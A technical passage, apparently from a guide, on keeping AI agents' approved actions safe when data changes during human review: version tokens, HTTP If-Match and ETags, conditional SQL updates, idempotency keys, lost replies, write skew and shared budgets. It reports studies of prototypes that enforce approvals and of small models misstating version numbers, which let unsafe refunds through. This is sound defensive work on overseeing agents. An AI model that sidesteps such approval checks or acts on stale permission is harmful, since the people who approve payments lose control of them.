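| Phi-4-mini | 14.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |
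| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | – | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 1.1% |

The 4.9% figure covers only the first set from the first three models, so it comes entirely from Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini stated a different version from the one it was shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 36.5%. When the runtime recorded the version itself, no unsafe writes got through for any model in either set.

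A wrong version number can let through a write that the check should refuse, because version numbers are consecutive and each change moves the record to the next one. In the refund case, the agent reads version 11 but writes "12" in its proposal. The check refuses the write while the order is still at version 11, but allows it once the other worker's refund has moved the order to version 12. The proposals had a field called `expected_version`, which a model could plausibly interpret as the version the order will have *after* the model's own write.

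Wrong version numbers also prevented some safe writes. Safe completions made up 37.8% of decisions when the check used the version the model stated, compared with 41.7% when it used the version the runtime recorded.

The main experiment did not detect the problem because its scripted proposals always copied the version correctly. The problem appeared only in proposals from real models.

Like the earlier refusal rates, these percentages aren't estimates for production. With no check, models that always proposed an action made an unsafe write in 41.7% of decisions. Against that baseline, the check stopped only about a quarter of Llama-3.2-3B's unsafe writes in the second set. The models were also small, compressed to run locally, and had their reasoning mode switched off. The two larger ones did much better, and today's leading models may copy a number almost perfectly. But Qwen3.5-27B did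 slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3-4B, so size alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Since the runtime already has the correct token, there is little reason to risk having the model copy it.

The refund tool that the model calls should accept an order number and an amount, but no version token, which the runtime adds itself. The runtime should store the token with the proposal rather than keep one "latest token" per order. Otherwise, if the agent reads the order again at 10:41 to answer a different question, version 12 replaces version 11 in the runtime's memory, and the fresh-token error recurs even though nobody wrote code to fetch a fresh token.

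### Counters, timestamps and content hashes

A version token can be a counter, a timestamp or a *content hash*, which is a short string calculated from the content so that different content almost certainly gives a different string.

| Token | When it changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | A program raises it with each change | A program forgets to raise it, or a restored backup brings back an old number |
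| Timestamp | A program stores the time of each change | Two changes get the same time |
| Content hash | The content changes | Old content returns, and its hash with it |

Timestamps are the weakest choice. HTTP's Last-Modified header gives the time in whole seconds. If the runtime reads the order at 10:00:00.2 and the other worker refunds it at 10:00:00.7, both states can have the timestamp 10:00:00, and the check passes despite the refund. Databases can store much more precise times, but servers' clocks may disagree, and an administrator can set a clock back.

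A content hash detects changes even when a program fails to increment a counter, provided the order system calculates the hash from the current content. However, formatting also affects the hash. `{"id":123,"status":"published"}` and `{"status":"published","id":123}` hold the same data but have different hashes, so a program that only reorders the fields can cause a false refusal. The May version of Agentic State Transfer therefore required servers to put JSON into a standard form before calculating the hash. It recommended hashes over counters, partly because identical states then get identical tags.

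That last property can be a drawback for approvals. If a value changes from A to B and back to A, comparing only the values shows no change. Programmers call this the *ABA problem*. Whether it matters depends on what happened in between.

Suppose a worker types a new delivery address into the wrong order and restores the old one a minute later. The order is again exactly as the approver saw it, and nothing has happened that affects the refund. A content hash check correctly allows the write, but a version counter has risen from 11 to 13, so checking it causes a false refusal.

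Now suppose the other worker refunds the order and the customer receives 80 GBP. Then a faulty import overwrites the order with yesterday's data, including "not refunded". The order again looks exactly as it did on the approver's screen, so its content hash matches and the second refund goes through. A counter at 13 stops the second refund, as long as the import raised the counter rather than restoring the old number with the old data.

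*Semantic Validators for HTTP* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a related draft, advises servers to include a revision number in the token if past changes affect whether a write is safe. Payments are one such case. A hash alone is better suited to targets where only the current content matters, such as a text file whose approver has checked every line.

Either a counter or a new random value for each change therefore suits the refund best. A model is very unlikely to guess the random value. Neither should go back to an old value when someone restores a backup.

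### Strong and weak ETags

A strong HTTP ETag changes whenever the content changes at all, while a weak one, which starts with `W/`, may stay the same after a change that the server considers insignificant. *Definition of validator weakness* (httpbis, 2008), a discussion in the HTTP working group, describes a weak tag as one that "does not always change when the resource changes".

Weak tags are useful for caching, since a browser can often keep using a page that differs only trivially from the current one. They are less suitable for approvals, because a change the server treats as insignificant may matter to the approver. For example, if the server ignores internal notes when generating the tag, a new note about suspected fraud leaves the tag unchanged.

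HTTP avoids this problem by not accepting weak tags for conditional writes. *Re: ETags, If-Match and database versions*, a message on the working group's mailing list, explains that the standard requires a strong comparison for If-Match. In a strong comparison, two tags match only if they are identical and neither is weak. If the runtime stores `W/"11"` and sends it back, the write fails even if the order hasn't changed.

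Some web servers mark a tag as weak when they compress a response, which can make every refund fail unexpectedly. It's better to ask for an uncompressed response and store the strong tag that comes with it. If a developer removes the `W/` instead, the server may accept the tag, but the tag isn't guaranteed to change with every edit.

Strong tags can make an approval fail even when the underlying data hasn't changed, because they must change whenever the response does. If the shop updates its software and the new version adds a field to every order's JSON, every strong tag changes, and every pending approval that relies on a strong tag fails. The update doesn't affect a version column in the database.

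### When the approver reads a web page and the agent writes JSON

The procedure assumes that the screen and the write concern the same web resource, but often they don't. The approver might open the shop's HTML order page while the agent reads and writes the same order as JSON at a different address. Each has its own ETag, because an ETag identifies one particular form of the content. The HTML page might have the tag `"html-52"` while the JSON has `"11"`.

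If the runtime stores the page's tag and sends it with the JSON write, it won't match the JSON tag, and the order system will refuse every refund. If both tags are small counters, they can match by coincidence, as with the model's wrong version number. Fetching the JSON tag at 10:42 instead repeats the fresh-token error.

Giving both forms the same ETag doesn't work either. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018) quotes the 2014 HTTP specification's rule that a tag shared by two forms at the same time is weak unless their data are identical. The HTML and JSON data always differ, so the shared tag would be weak and If-Match would not accept it.

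The simplest solution is for the runtime to fetch the JSON, draw its own approval screen from it and store the JSON's tag, which requires nothing new. The July version of Agentic State Transfer has a similar basic mode, in which the server names one resource that contains the complete state, and clients send all protected changes to it with its strong ETag. If approvers must use the shop's own page, the shop can build it from a single read of the order and include the order's version number in a hidden field.

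Jurkovikj's other proposal is a second kind of tag for the order itself, whatever form it takes. The server sends it in a new header, Semantic-ETag, and the client returns it in another, If-Semantic-Match:

```
GET /orders/4711/page          (HTML, for people)
  reply:  ETag: "html-52"
          Semantic-ETag: "order-v11"

GET /orders/4711               (JSON, for programs)
  reply:  ETag: "11"
          Semantic-ETag: "order-v11"

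PUT /orders/4711
If-Semantic-Match: "order-v11"
  reply:  412 Precondition Failed
```

The runtime can now store the tag from the page that the approver read and use it for the JSON write. The tag must change whenever the order changes in a way that could make a pending action unsafe, but it can stay the same when only the page design changes. The server must compare the tag and update the order in one atomic step, and this applies to every program that can update the order, including background jobs and administrators' tools. If the server accepts a write but carries it out later, the condition must remain in force until then.

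The main danger is a server that doesn't support the new request header. HTTP servers can ignore headers they don't recognise, so such a server would carry out the refund without checking the condition and report success. Receiving a Semantic-ETag doesn't prove that the server supports If-Semantic-Match, because Jurkovikj allows servers to send the first without enforcing the second. The runtime needs explicit confirmation, for example in the documentation, that the server enforces the condition for that resource and type of request.

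Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after at most six months unless their author renews them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the HTTP standards, listed the first version of *Semantic Validators for HTTP* as an individual draft in May 2026. That draft's document history shows a second version on 27 July and no adoption by a working group as of the latest entry, on 5 August. The first version of Agentic State Transfer (Jurkovikj, 2025) dates from 10 December 2025. The July versions of both drafts expire on 28 January 2027. Jurkovikj has already changed both substantially between versions, so a runtime that adopts the new headers now may need updating if the drafts change again.

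## Sending the conditional write and reading the result

At 10:42 the runtime holds an approval for an 80 GBP refund on order 4711 at version 11. It must send that version in a form the order system will check, then determine from the reply whether the refund happened. The right form depends on the kind of system that holds the order. Determining the outcome is usually easy, but it is hard if no reply arrives.

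### What an HTTP server does with If-Match

The rules for the web are in IETF's *RFC 9110*, the current HTTP standard, whose title is *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022). As RFC Editor (2022) announced, it replaced nine earlier documents, including RFC 7232, which older guides to conditional requests still cite. A server that supports If-Match handles the refund in three steps:

1. It makes its ordinary checks, such as whether the sender has logged in and may change the order. If these lead to an error or a redirect, it returns that and ignores If-Match.
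2. It compares the tag in If-Match with the order's current tag.
3. If the tags match, it carries out the write. Otherwise it must not carry it out.

Because of this sequence, the runtime can't tell from a login or permission error whether the version has changed. If its login has expired by 10:42, it gets the same error whether the order is at version 11 or 12. After logging in again, it should send the same request with the same tag.

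Step 2 uses strong comparison, which weak tags always fail. The IETF requires this because the client wants to stop the write if the data has changed at all. If-None-Match, a related header used mostly for caching, uses weak comparison. This difference fits the harm a mistake would do, though a participant in the mailing-list discussion *ETags, If-Match and database versions* felt that it was backwards. If a server wrongly treats two versions as equal, a browser shows a slightly old page with If-None-Match, but the shop pays 80 GBP twice with If-Match.

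If-Match can also list several tags, and the condition is true if any of them matches. An approver sees one version, so the runtime should send only that version's tag.

Both headers accept an asterisk instead of a tag:

| Header | Condition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `If-Match: *` | Something exists at this address | Avoid recreating a deleted record |
| `If-None-Match: *` | Nothing exists at this address | Avoid overwriting a record when creating one |

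`If-Match: *` doesn't protect the refund, because it only checks that the order exists, which is true at both version 11 and version 12. `If-None-Match: *` works when the approved action is to create something. Suppose the shop stored the refund as a separate record at `/orders/4711/refund`, and the approver saw that there wasn't one yet. If the agent and the other worker both sent a PUT to that address with `If-None-Match: *`, only the first would succeed. If the server instead gave each new refund its own address, both would succeed.

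If a server supplies a modification date but no ETag, the client can send that date back in If-Unmodified-Since. Besides the timestamp problems described earlier, this header can fail silently, because the server must ignore it if the date is invalid or the record has no modification date. The write then goes ahead without the check.

### Refusals: 412 and 428

If an If-Match condition is false, the IETF forbids the write. The server may send 412 Precondition Failed or, if the requested change seems to have been made already, report success. The second option matters when the reply to an earlier attempt was lost. If a PUT fails an If-None-Match condition, the server must send 412.

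A request with no condition normally goes through. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the reply 428 Precondition Required, which lets servers refuse such requests. It is typically used to prevent lost updates. Servers don't have to support it, and a client that doesn't recognise it treats it as a general error in the request.

An order system that answers every unconditional refund with 428 protects itself against programs that omit the condition, including the other worker's software. But it can't check where a client got its token. The reply should explain how to resubmit the request, and the sample page in Nottingham and Fielding's draft suggests using If-Match. An agent that read this advice might fetch the current tag, version 12, and send that, or it might send `If-Match: *`, which is formally a condition. For an approved action, a 428 means that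 the runtime lost the token between the approval and the write. The runtime should get the token from the approval record.

In the 2025 exchange *Response for unsupported conditional request*, Thomson confirmed that a server that doesn't support If-Match may ignore it. One participant compared the situation to an invented header that clients couldn't count on because few servers would support it. The reply asked whether servers could safely ignore If-Match, given that HTTP allows new headers on the basis that they can be safely ignored. Ignoring it isn't safe for an approved refund, so the runtime's developers should check the server's documentation and confirm its behaviour by sending a test write with an old tag.

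### The refund as requests and replies

The full write looks like this, with the three replies that the runtime might get:

```
PUT /orders/4711
If-Match: "11"
Content-Type: application/json

{"delivered": true, "defective": true, "amount_gbp": 80,
 "refunded": true, "refund_gbp": 80}

order still at version 11
  reply:  204 No Content
          ETag: "12"

other worker has already moved it to version 12
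  reply:  412 Precondition Failed

same request without If-Match, on a strict server
  reply:  428 Precondition Required
```

In the first reply, the ETag identifies the version that the write created. Fielding's text specifies this for both 200 and 204 replies and notes that other rules sometimes prevent a server from sending a tag after a PUT. A missing tag therefore doesn't mean the write failed. If the reply includes a tag, the runtime should store it with the approval as part of the result, but shouldn't use it for another approved write unless an approver has seen version 12.

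Status codes tell the runtime about the latest request, which isn't always the same as telling it about the refund:

| Reply | Did this request change the order? |
|---|---|
| 200 or 204 | Yes, or the server judged that the change had already been made |
| 202 Accepted | Not yet, and perhaps it never will |
| 401 or 403 | No, and the server hasn't tested the version |
| 412 | No, but an earlier attempt may have done |
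| 428 | No, because the request carried no condition |
| 500, 502 or 504 | Unknown |
| No reply | Unknown |

A 202 reply means only that the server has accepted the request for later processing, though it is easy to misread as success. HTTP has no way to send the final status afterwards, so the runtime has to check for it, for example at an address given in the reply. The approver's screen should show "pending" until the runtime has the final status.

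### The same write in SQL

If the runtime has direct access to the order database, it can use the SQL update from earlier, here with a RETURNING clause:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = true, refund_gbp = 80,
       version = version + 1
WHERE  id = 4711 AND version = 11
RETURNING version;
```

As before, the runtime reads the result from the number of changed rows. PostgreSQL's RETURNING clause also supplies the new version number. The change becomes permanent only when the transaction commits, so the runtime shouldn't report success before then.

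Suppose the agent and the other worker both send this update, each expecting version 11. At PostgreSQL's default setting, called Read Committed, the updates meet as follows:

| Other worker's connection | Agent's connection |
|---|---|
| Updates the order to version 12 but hasn't committed | |
| | Finds the order at version 11, sees that another transaction is changing it, and waits |
| Commits | |
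| | Tests the WHERE clause again on the new row: 12 is not 11, so it changes no rows |

The second test makes the pattern safe. Without it, PostgreSQL would apply the agent's update based on a version that no longer existed. If the other worker's transaction rolls back instead of committing, the order stays at version 11 and the agent's update succeeds.

At the stricter settings, Repeatable Read and Serializable, PostgreSQL doesn't repeat the test. After the other worker commits, the agent's update fails with error 40001, "could not serialize access due to concurrent update". The usual remedy is to run the whole transaction again. This is safe if the new transaction still requires version 11, because it will then change no rows, but not if it starts by reading the order's current version and requires that instead.

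To check facts instead of the version, the developer replaces the version test with the conditions:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = true, refund_gbp = 80,
       version = version + 1
WHERE  id = 4711
  AND  delivered AND defective AND NOT refunded
  AND  amount_gbp = 80;
```

If this update has to wait for the other worker's refund, PostgreSQL then checks the new row, finds that `refunded` is now true and changes nothing. If it has to wait for a correction to the customer's name, all the conditions still hold, and the update moves the order from version 12 to version 13. If `defective` is empty, the condition isn't true and the refund doesn't go through.

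The update still has to raise the version, even if it doesn't test the version itself, because other pending approvals may depend on it. It should also change only the columns that belong to the refund. Replacing the whole order is safe after a version check, but a fact check can pass even when other columns have changed since the read. If the runtime wrote back the complete order from 10:00, the refund would be correct but the customer's name would revert to the old spelling.

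The refund requires version 11 and a limit of at least 80 GBP, as chosen earlier. The version check goes in the WHERE clause, as shown. The limit is in another table, so adding it to the clause doesn't guard against every simultaneous change. Guarding against all of them requires the methods for several records.

A count of zero can mean that the order is at a later version, that somebody deleted it, or that the runtime sent the wrong order number. A separate SELECT afterwards can help find the reason, but the runtime shouldn't use the version it returns for another write under the same approval.

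### Conditional writes in six services

Many agents write to cloud services, which offer similar conditional writes under different names. The table shows them as of 2025. Providers change these features, so developers should check the current documentation for the exact operation they use.

| Service | Token | Test | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon DynamoDB | An attribute that the application maintains, such as `version` | `ConditionExpression`, for example `version = :seen` | `ConditionalCheckFailedException`, with HTTP code 400 |
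| Amazon S3 | The object's ETag | `If-Match`; `If-None-Match: *` for a new object | 412, or 409 if another operation interferes during the write |
| Google Cloud Storage | The object's `generation` number | `ifGenerationMatch`; the value 0 requires that no object exists | 412 |
| Kubernetes | `metadata.resourceVersion` | The same value in the object sent with the update | 409 |
| Google Calendar | The event's `etag` | `If-Match` | 412 |
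| Microsoft Graph | `@odata.etag` | `If-Match`, on resources that support it | 412 |

DynamoDB, a database, is the most flexible of these because the condition can test any attribute of the item being written, so it can check the version, the facts or both. However, DynamoDB doesn't maintain a version number automatically, so every program that writes to the table has to increment one.

The two storage services check the object as a whole. In Google Cloud Storage, `generation` changes when someone replaces an object's content, and a separate number, `metageneration`, changes when someone updates its metadata. If the approver relied on a file's label as well as its text, the write needs conditions on both numbers.

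Kubernetes, which manages software running on groups of computers, puts the token in the object's `resourceVersion` field instead of in a header. The token changes even when Kubernetes only updates the object's status, so an object whose status changes often causes many false refusals. For many built-in types, an update that leaves out `resourceVersion` is unconditional.

Services report failed conditions with different codes, and some of those codes also cover other errors. A Kubernetes 409 can mean that the version is old or that an object of the same name already exists, and the `reason` field distinguishes the two. DynamoDB returns HTTP 400 for malformed requests as well as failed conditions. A runtime that checks only the number might treat an outdated approval as a programming error, or the reverse. The runtime therefore needs a small translation for each service that classifies the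 reply as "applied", "refused because the condition failed", "another error" or "unknown".

### When a tool wrapper drops the token

An agent rarely calls these services directly. A *tool wrapper*, which is a small piece of software that presents the service to the model as a few simple functions, usually makes the calls. Here is a wrapper that removes the protection:

```
def get_order(order_id):
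    reply = http.get("/orders/" + order_id)
    return reply.json()

def save_order(order_id, order):
    http.put("/orders/" + order_id, json=order)
```

The ETag arrives in the reply's headers, but the first function returns only the content, so the second function has no tag to send. The order system then accepts the write whatever version the order has reached, and the last write to arrive wins.

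The wrapper looks correct and works as long as only one program changes the order. Version tokens in the response body can also be lost. Developers often trim responses to save space before passing them to a model, and they may remove `@odata.etag` and `resourceVersion` because these fields look unnecessary. If the runtime then builds its update from the trimmed copy, the update no longer includes the condition.

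HTTP has a rule against this for some intermediaries. According to the IETF, a server that isn't responsible for the record and can't act as a cache for it must pass the conditional headers on when it forwards the request. The rule doesn't apply to a tool wrapper that makes a new request instead of forwarding the agent's, so the wrapper's developer has to copy the token into the new request.

The repaired version keeps the tag with the content and refuses to write without it:

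```
def read_order(order_id):
    reply = http.get("/orders/" + order_id)
    return {"content": reply.json(),
            "version": reply.headers["ETag"]}

def execute(approval):
    if not approval.version:
        raise MissingVersion
    return http.put(approval.target,
                    json=approval.new_content,
                    headers={"If-Match": approval.version})
```

`execute` returns both the content and the whole reply, but the runtime passes only the content to the model. If a wrapper turns every reply into "done" or "failed", the runtime can't distinguish a refused refund from one whose outcome is unknown.

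### When the reply is lost

Suppose that the other worker never touches the order. The agent's write succeeds, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives:

```
10:42:00  PUT /orders/4711   If-Match: "11"
            refund accepted, order now at version 12
            (reply lost)

10:42:30  PUT /orders/4711   If-Match: "11"
            reply:  412 Precondition Failed
```

The second reply is correct, because the order is no longer at version 11. But it looks exactly like the refusal the runtime would get if another worker had refunded the order. If the runtime treats it as a refusal, it will report to the approver that the refund didn't happen. If it fetches version 12 and tries again, the customer receives 160 GBP.

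The runtime can safely resend the same request. Only one write can move the order on from version 11, so the agent's refund happens at most once, as long as the old token never becomes valid again. That condition is another reason to prefer a counter to a content hash here. If a retry fails, the runtime can't determine from the version check alone whether its own first attempt changed the order.

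#### The server recognises the result

When the second PUT arrives, the server may find that the order already contains an 80 GBP refund. The IETF's allowance for changes already made then lets it report success instead of sending 412.

But a server that compares only content will also report success after the other worker's refund. The customer would have the right amount of money, but the runtime would record that the agent had issued the refund. The result could be worse if the order contains two defective items at 80 GBP each and two workers each try to refund one. The second write could get a success reply even though it did nothing, leaving the customer 80 GBP short.

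The IETF recommends sending 412 for every failed condition when programs make very similar changes without coordinating, such as when several programs increment a shared number. Always sending 412 is also the better choice for refunds, together with a way to identify each attempt.

#### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* is a value that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. The server stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the action.

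An approved action must keep the same idempotency key across every attempt. The runtime should create the key with the approval and save it before the first request, so that it survives a crash. A library that makes a new key for each retry gives no protection. The server should look up the key before it tests the version. Otherwise, a retry of a successful write would get a 412 even though the server has recorded the original success.

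An idempotency key can't replace the version check, which detects changes made by others. The key only protects against repeats of the agent's own request. The other worker's refund has a different key, so with the key alone, the server would treat the two refunds as separate actions and pay both.

#### An operation identifier in the same transaction

If the shop controls the order database, it can store the approval's identifier in the same transaction as the refund:

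```
BEGIN;

INSERT INTO operations (approval_id, order_id)
VALUES ('apr-9031', 4711);        -- approval_id is unique

UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = true, refund_gbp = 80,
       version = version + 1
WHERE  id = 4711 AND version = 11;

-- one row changed:  COMMIT
-- no rows changed:  ROLLBACK
```

The database saves both the refund and the identifier `apr-9031`, or neither. If the reply is lost, the runtime looks for the identifier. If it is there, the agent's refund took place, even if the order has changed since. Writing the identifier to a log after the refund would be less reliable, because a crash between the two steps would leave a refund with no identifier.

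The unique identifier also handles a retry that overlaps with the original. PostgreSQL makes the second INSERT wait until the first transaction finishes. If the first commits, the second fails with a duplicate-key error, which the runtime can treat as confirmation that the refund is complete.

If the identifier isn't there, the refund hasn't happened so far, but the original request may still be waiting in a queue and could arrive after the runtime has reported a failure.

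### How AID-Guard deals with uncertain outcomes

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a prototype designed to control agents' actions from approval to final result, with late arrivals as a central concern. At the moment of the write, the prototype checks that the request is exactly the approved one. If the approval depended on a state that can change, it also has the provider (the outside service that carries out the action, such as a payment company) check the version, ETag or lock.

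Each approved use is a *reservation*. If a reply is lost, the reservation stays occupied, so nobody can use the approval again or issue a replacement. AID-Guard then asks the provider about the original request. What follows depends on the answer:

- If the provider has a completed result, that result closes the reservation.
- If the provider confirms that nothing happened and blocks the original request from taking effect later, AID-Guard either releases the reservation or passes it to exactly one replacement.
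- If the provider can do neither, the outcome remains uncertain, and AID-Guard allows no automatic retry and no replacement.

Tong and colleagues call the block in the second case a delivery fence. Without it, the runtime might stop waiting for a payment request at 10:43 and send a replacement, and the original might then arrive at 10:44. If the two requests were writes to the order, the version check would stop one of them. But a payment service that has no version to compare, and that receives a different idempotency key with each request, would make both payments. Cancelling the retry in the runtime isn't enough, because the original may already be on its way.

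The test with the payment company Stripe had 210 trials in seven groups of 30, including exact repeats, repeats with the same key but different content, and attempts to bypass AID-Guard. All ended as predicted. Wherever a payment object should have existed, a query to Stripe found exactly one. In 30 further cases, Stripe cancelled an existing payment, refused a later attempt to confirm it and accepted one replacement.

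Another 30 tests sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation won every time, so these tests didn't cover what happens when the payment goes through first, though other trials covered ordinary payments and lost replies. In ten more tests, the program crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before AID-Guard had recorded it. After restarting, AID-Guard held back the replacement until it had checked with Stripe. Ten tests with the email service Resend also produced no duplicates, but the protection against repeats there lasts only 24 hours, which is how long Resend keeps its idempotency keys.

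These results are good evidence that the design can work with an existing payment service, as long as the service lets clients look up a result and reliably cancel a request. The tests covered only Stripe's test mode, in which no real money moves, and a limited set of failures on a computer the researchers controlled. Tong and colleagues don't claim that the results prove how Stripe behaves in general.

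AID-Guard is also slow. A normal action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without it, and recovery from a lost reply took 10 seconds on average. These delays hardly matter after a 42-minute approval. A bigger problem was that agents completed less of their ordinary work when each call had to match its approval exactly. One of the two models tested finished 20 of 48 harmless tasks, down from 41. Across both models, AID-Guard's strictest setting accounted for 38 additional failures, which were not caused by its handling of lost replies. In 33 of them, the model had used an approved function with different arguments.

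### Checking before a retry

A lighter approach is to check the target before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a tool wrapper that does this. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended result is present. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper retries only on false, with the same idempotency key.

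The tests used a simulator and one language model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed writes and conflicts at three levels. At the highest, the probability of a timeout was 35%. For comparison, another version of the agent retried immediately and used no idempotency keys. Each version had 25 runs per task and fault level, and the table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action:

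| Faults | Customer: retry at once | Customer: check first | Invoice: retry at once | Invoice: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The reduction is large, although Mansoor and colleagues overstate its certainty. They call it statistically significant in every setting, but their p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low level and 0.0622 at the medium level, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also can't separate the effect of checking from that of the idempotency keys, because the immediate-retry version had neither.

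A fifth of runs still had duplicates at the highest fault level. One likely reason is that a check can read an outdated copy and wrongly report that nothing has happened. The wrapper's retry carries the original idempotency key, so a server that supports such keys should still detect the repeat. But the wrapper calculates the key partly from the time, rounded to an interval, so if the agent itself made the same call again later, that call could get a new key. Using the approval's identifier as the key avoids this.

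The customer task had a 100% success rate with the wrapper even when some runs sent duplicate messages, because the formal definition of success covered the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages. A check on the final state can easily miss duplicate actions, such as a second refund payment on an order marked "refunded".

In a separate run at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues tried checking without ever retrying. This produced about 80% success and 20% duplicates, compared with 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying. The gap is small and comes from one task, so it doesn't establish which is better, but it suggests that an automatic retry has little benefit when the target can't reject a repeat.

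The published algorithm has a flaw that developers shouldn't copy. It returns "failure" after its last permitted retry without reading the reply to that retry, and also returns "failure" if the final check comes back as unknown. An approver who sees "failure" may approve another refund, so the runtime needs to report "unknown" as a separate result.

For the refund, a check on whether the order is refunded can't tell the agent's refund from the other worker's. The approval identifier can, and because the order system also tests the version, the runtime can safely retry even if its check was out of date. After a lost reply, it should proceed as follows:

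1. Mark the outcome as unknown and keep the approval reserved.
2. Look up `apr-9031` in the main database, since a replica may be behind. If it is there, the refund is complete.
3. If it isn't there, send the same request again, with the same content, the same key and version 11.
4. If the reply is success, the refund is complete. If the reply is lost again, return to step 2.
5. If the reply is 412, look up `apr-9031` once more, because the original request may have arrived between steps 2 and 3.

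If the identifier is still missing after step 5, the agent's refund didn't happen. A delayed copy of the request can't carry it out later either, because the order has moved past version 11.

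## Conditions that involve several records or systems

Requiring version 11 protects the refund against changes to the order, but not against changes to the refund limit, which is in another record. If a manager lowers the limit from 100 GBP to 50 GBP at 10:41, the agent's write still passes the check at 10:42 and pays out 80 GBP.

Lyu and colleagues tested this sequence with ATR, their prototype that rechecks the conditions behind a pending action. After ATR confirmed that the refund was within the limit, the test lowered the limit, and ATR sent the write. When the database compared only the order's version, it accepted the write all 100 times. When it also compared the version token of the limit record, it refused the write all 100 times. The test repeats a single scheduled sequence, so it shows that the gap exists and that the second token closes it. It doesn't measure how often a limit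 changes between the check and the write in practice.

If the order system can't check the limit's token, ATR records the condition as unguarded. It then blocks the write if the condition concerns safety or authority, or if the action is irreversible.

### Write skew

The limit at least has a version of its own. A rule about a total may not, as in the earlier example from Peng and Wu, where a team has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Suppose an approver has allowed two transfers of 1 credit each, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's:

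| Step | Transfer from Alice | Transfer from Bob | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 9, so 1 more is allowed | | 9 |
| 2 | | Reads 9, so 1 more is allowed | 9 |
| 3 | Debits Alice's account | | 10 |
| 4 | | Debits Bob's account | 11 |

This is *write skew*, in which two transactions each rely on data that the other is about to change, write to different records, and together break a rule that neither would have broken alone. If the transfers had run one after the other, the second would have read 10 and stopped.

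Version checks on the two accounts don't catch this. If the system calculates the team's spending by adding up its transfers, no single record has a version that could reveal the conflict, because each transfer adds a new entry to the list.

The same thing happens with code. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes one agent that finds no references to a definition and removes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the code no longer works. Giving each agent its own files to edit therefore doesn't solve the problem. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that agents with separate write areas can still read anything, including data that another agent is halfway through changing.

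Showing agents the current total also doesn't reliably keep them within a shared limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a shared limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded it in all five trials without a live count and in four of five with one. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every trial stopped at exactly 20. Five trials per version is a small sample, but the last result follows from how the software works and doesn't depend on the agents trying to stay within the limit.

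### How separate checks overspend a budget

Peng and Wu use *stale authorization* to mean acting on permission after the facts behind it have changed. A stale approval is a stale authorization in which a person gave the permission some time earlier.

Peng and Wu measured the effect with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for only 50. One version of the program read the team's spending, checked the rule and then made the transfer, without coordinating these steps. It made an average of 79.4 transfers over five runs. A second version passed the spending figure to Cedar, an established engine for evaluating access rules, and made an average of 80.8. All four versions that coordinated the check with the transfer, including a single global lock and two modes of their prototype, MasuGate, made exactly 50 and refused the other 206.

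Cedar applied the rule correctly to the figure it received, but this was still check-then-write, and a better rule engine can't close that gap.

MasuGate requires each rule and action to name the shared facts it reads or changes, such as `team-budget:research`. Actions that name the same fact take turns, and each must finish its write before the next one's check begins. All other actions can run in parallel. The aim is for the result to always match what the actions would produce if they ran one at a time in some order, each checked against the state just before it.

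Making actions take turns only where necessary is faster than using a global lock when the actions take time. With 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 under the global lock. With no added work, the global lock was slightly faster. MasuGate's guarantee fails if a developer leaves a fact off the list, or if another program changes the budget directly in the database.

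Protecting one total also leaves the others exposed. In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, Peng and Wu ran Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose built-in guard for each agent's daily costs worked in every run. But the toolkit checked the team budget and the stock level separately, before the order went through, and in every run one team and one stock item exceeded their limits. The toolkit completed an average of 71.6 orders, of which 59.0 were valid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid.

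### Reserving a budget while the approver decides

Coordinating the check and the write for a few milliseconds doesn't keep money available during a 42-minute review. Other people may spend the rest of the budget in the meantime. MasuGate can handle a waiting action in three ways:

| Treatment | Others who want to spend | The approved action |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck after approval | Can spend everything that is left | Refused if too little remains |
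| Hold on the budget | Have to wait for the approver | Keeps its place |
| Reservation | Can spend what isn't reserved | Keeps its share |

Rechecking is safe, but an action may fail after the approver allows it. The recheck has to count everything spent up to the moment it runs, including spending during the review, using the budget system's own clock.

A *reservation* sets aside the amount that the action needs. Suppose the support team may refund 1,000 GBP a day and has already refunded 900 GBP. When the agent proposes the 80 GBP refund, the runtime reserves that amount:

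```
UPDATE refund_budget
SET    reserved_gbp = reserved_gbp + 80
WHERE  team = 'support'
  AND  spent_gbp + reserved_gbp + 80 <= limit_gbp;
```

If the statement changes one row, the 80 GBP is reserved. A second proposal for 80 GBP then changes no rows, because only 20 GBP is left, and the runtime can report this before anyone reviews it. The runtime can still reserve 15 GBP for another proposal. When the refund happens, the runtime moves the 80 GBP from `reserved_gbp` to `spent_gbp`. If the approver rejects the refund, the runtime subtracts the amount from `reserved_gbp`. Each reservation needs an identifier, so that a repeated request can't use or cancel it twice, and an expiry time in case nobody answers.

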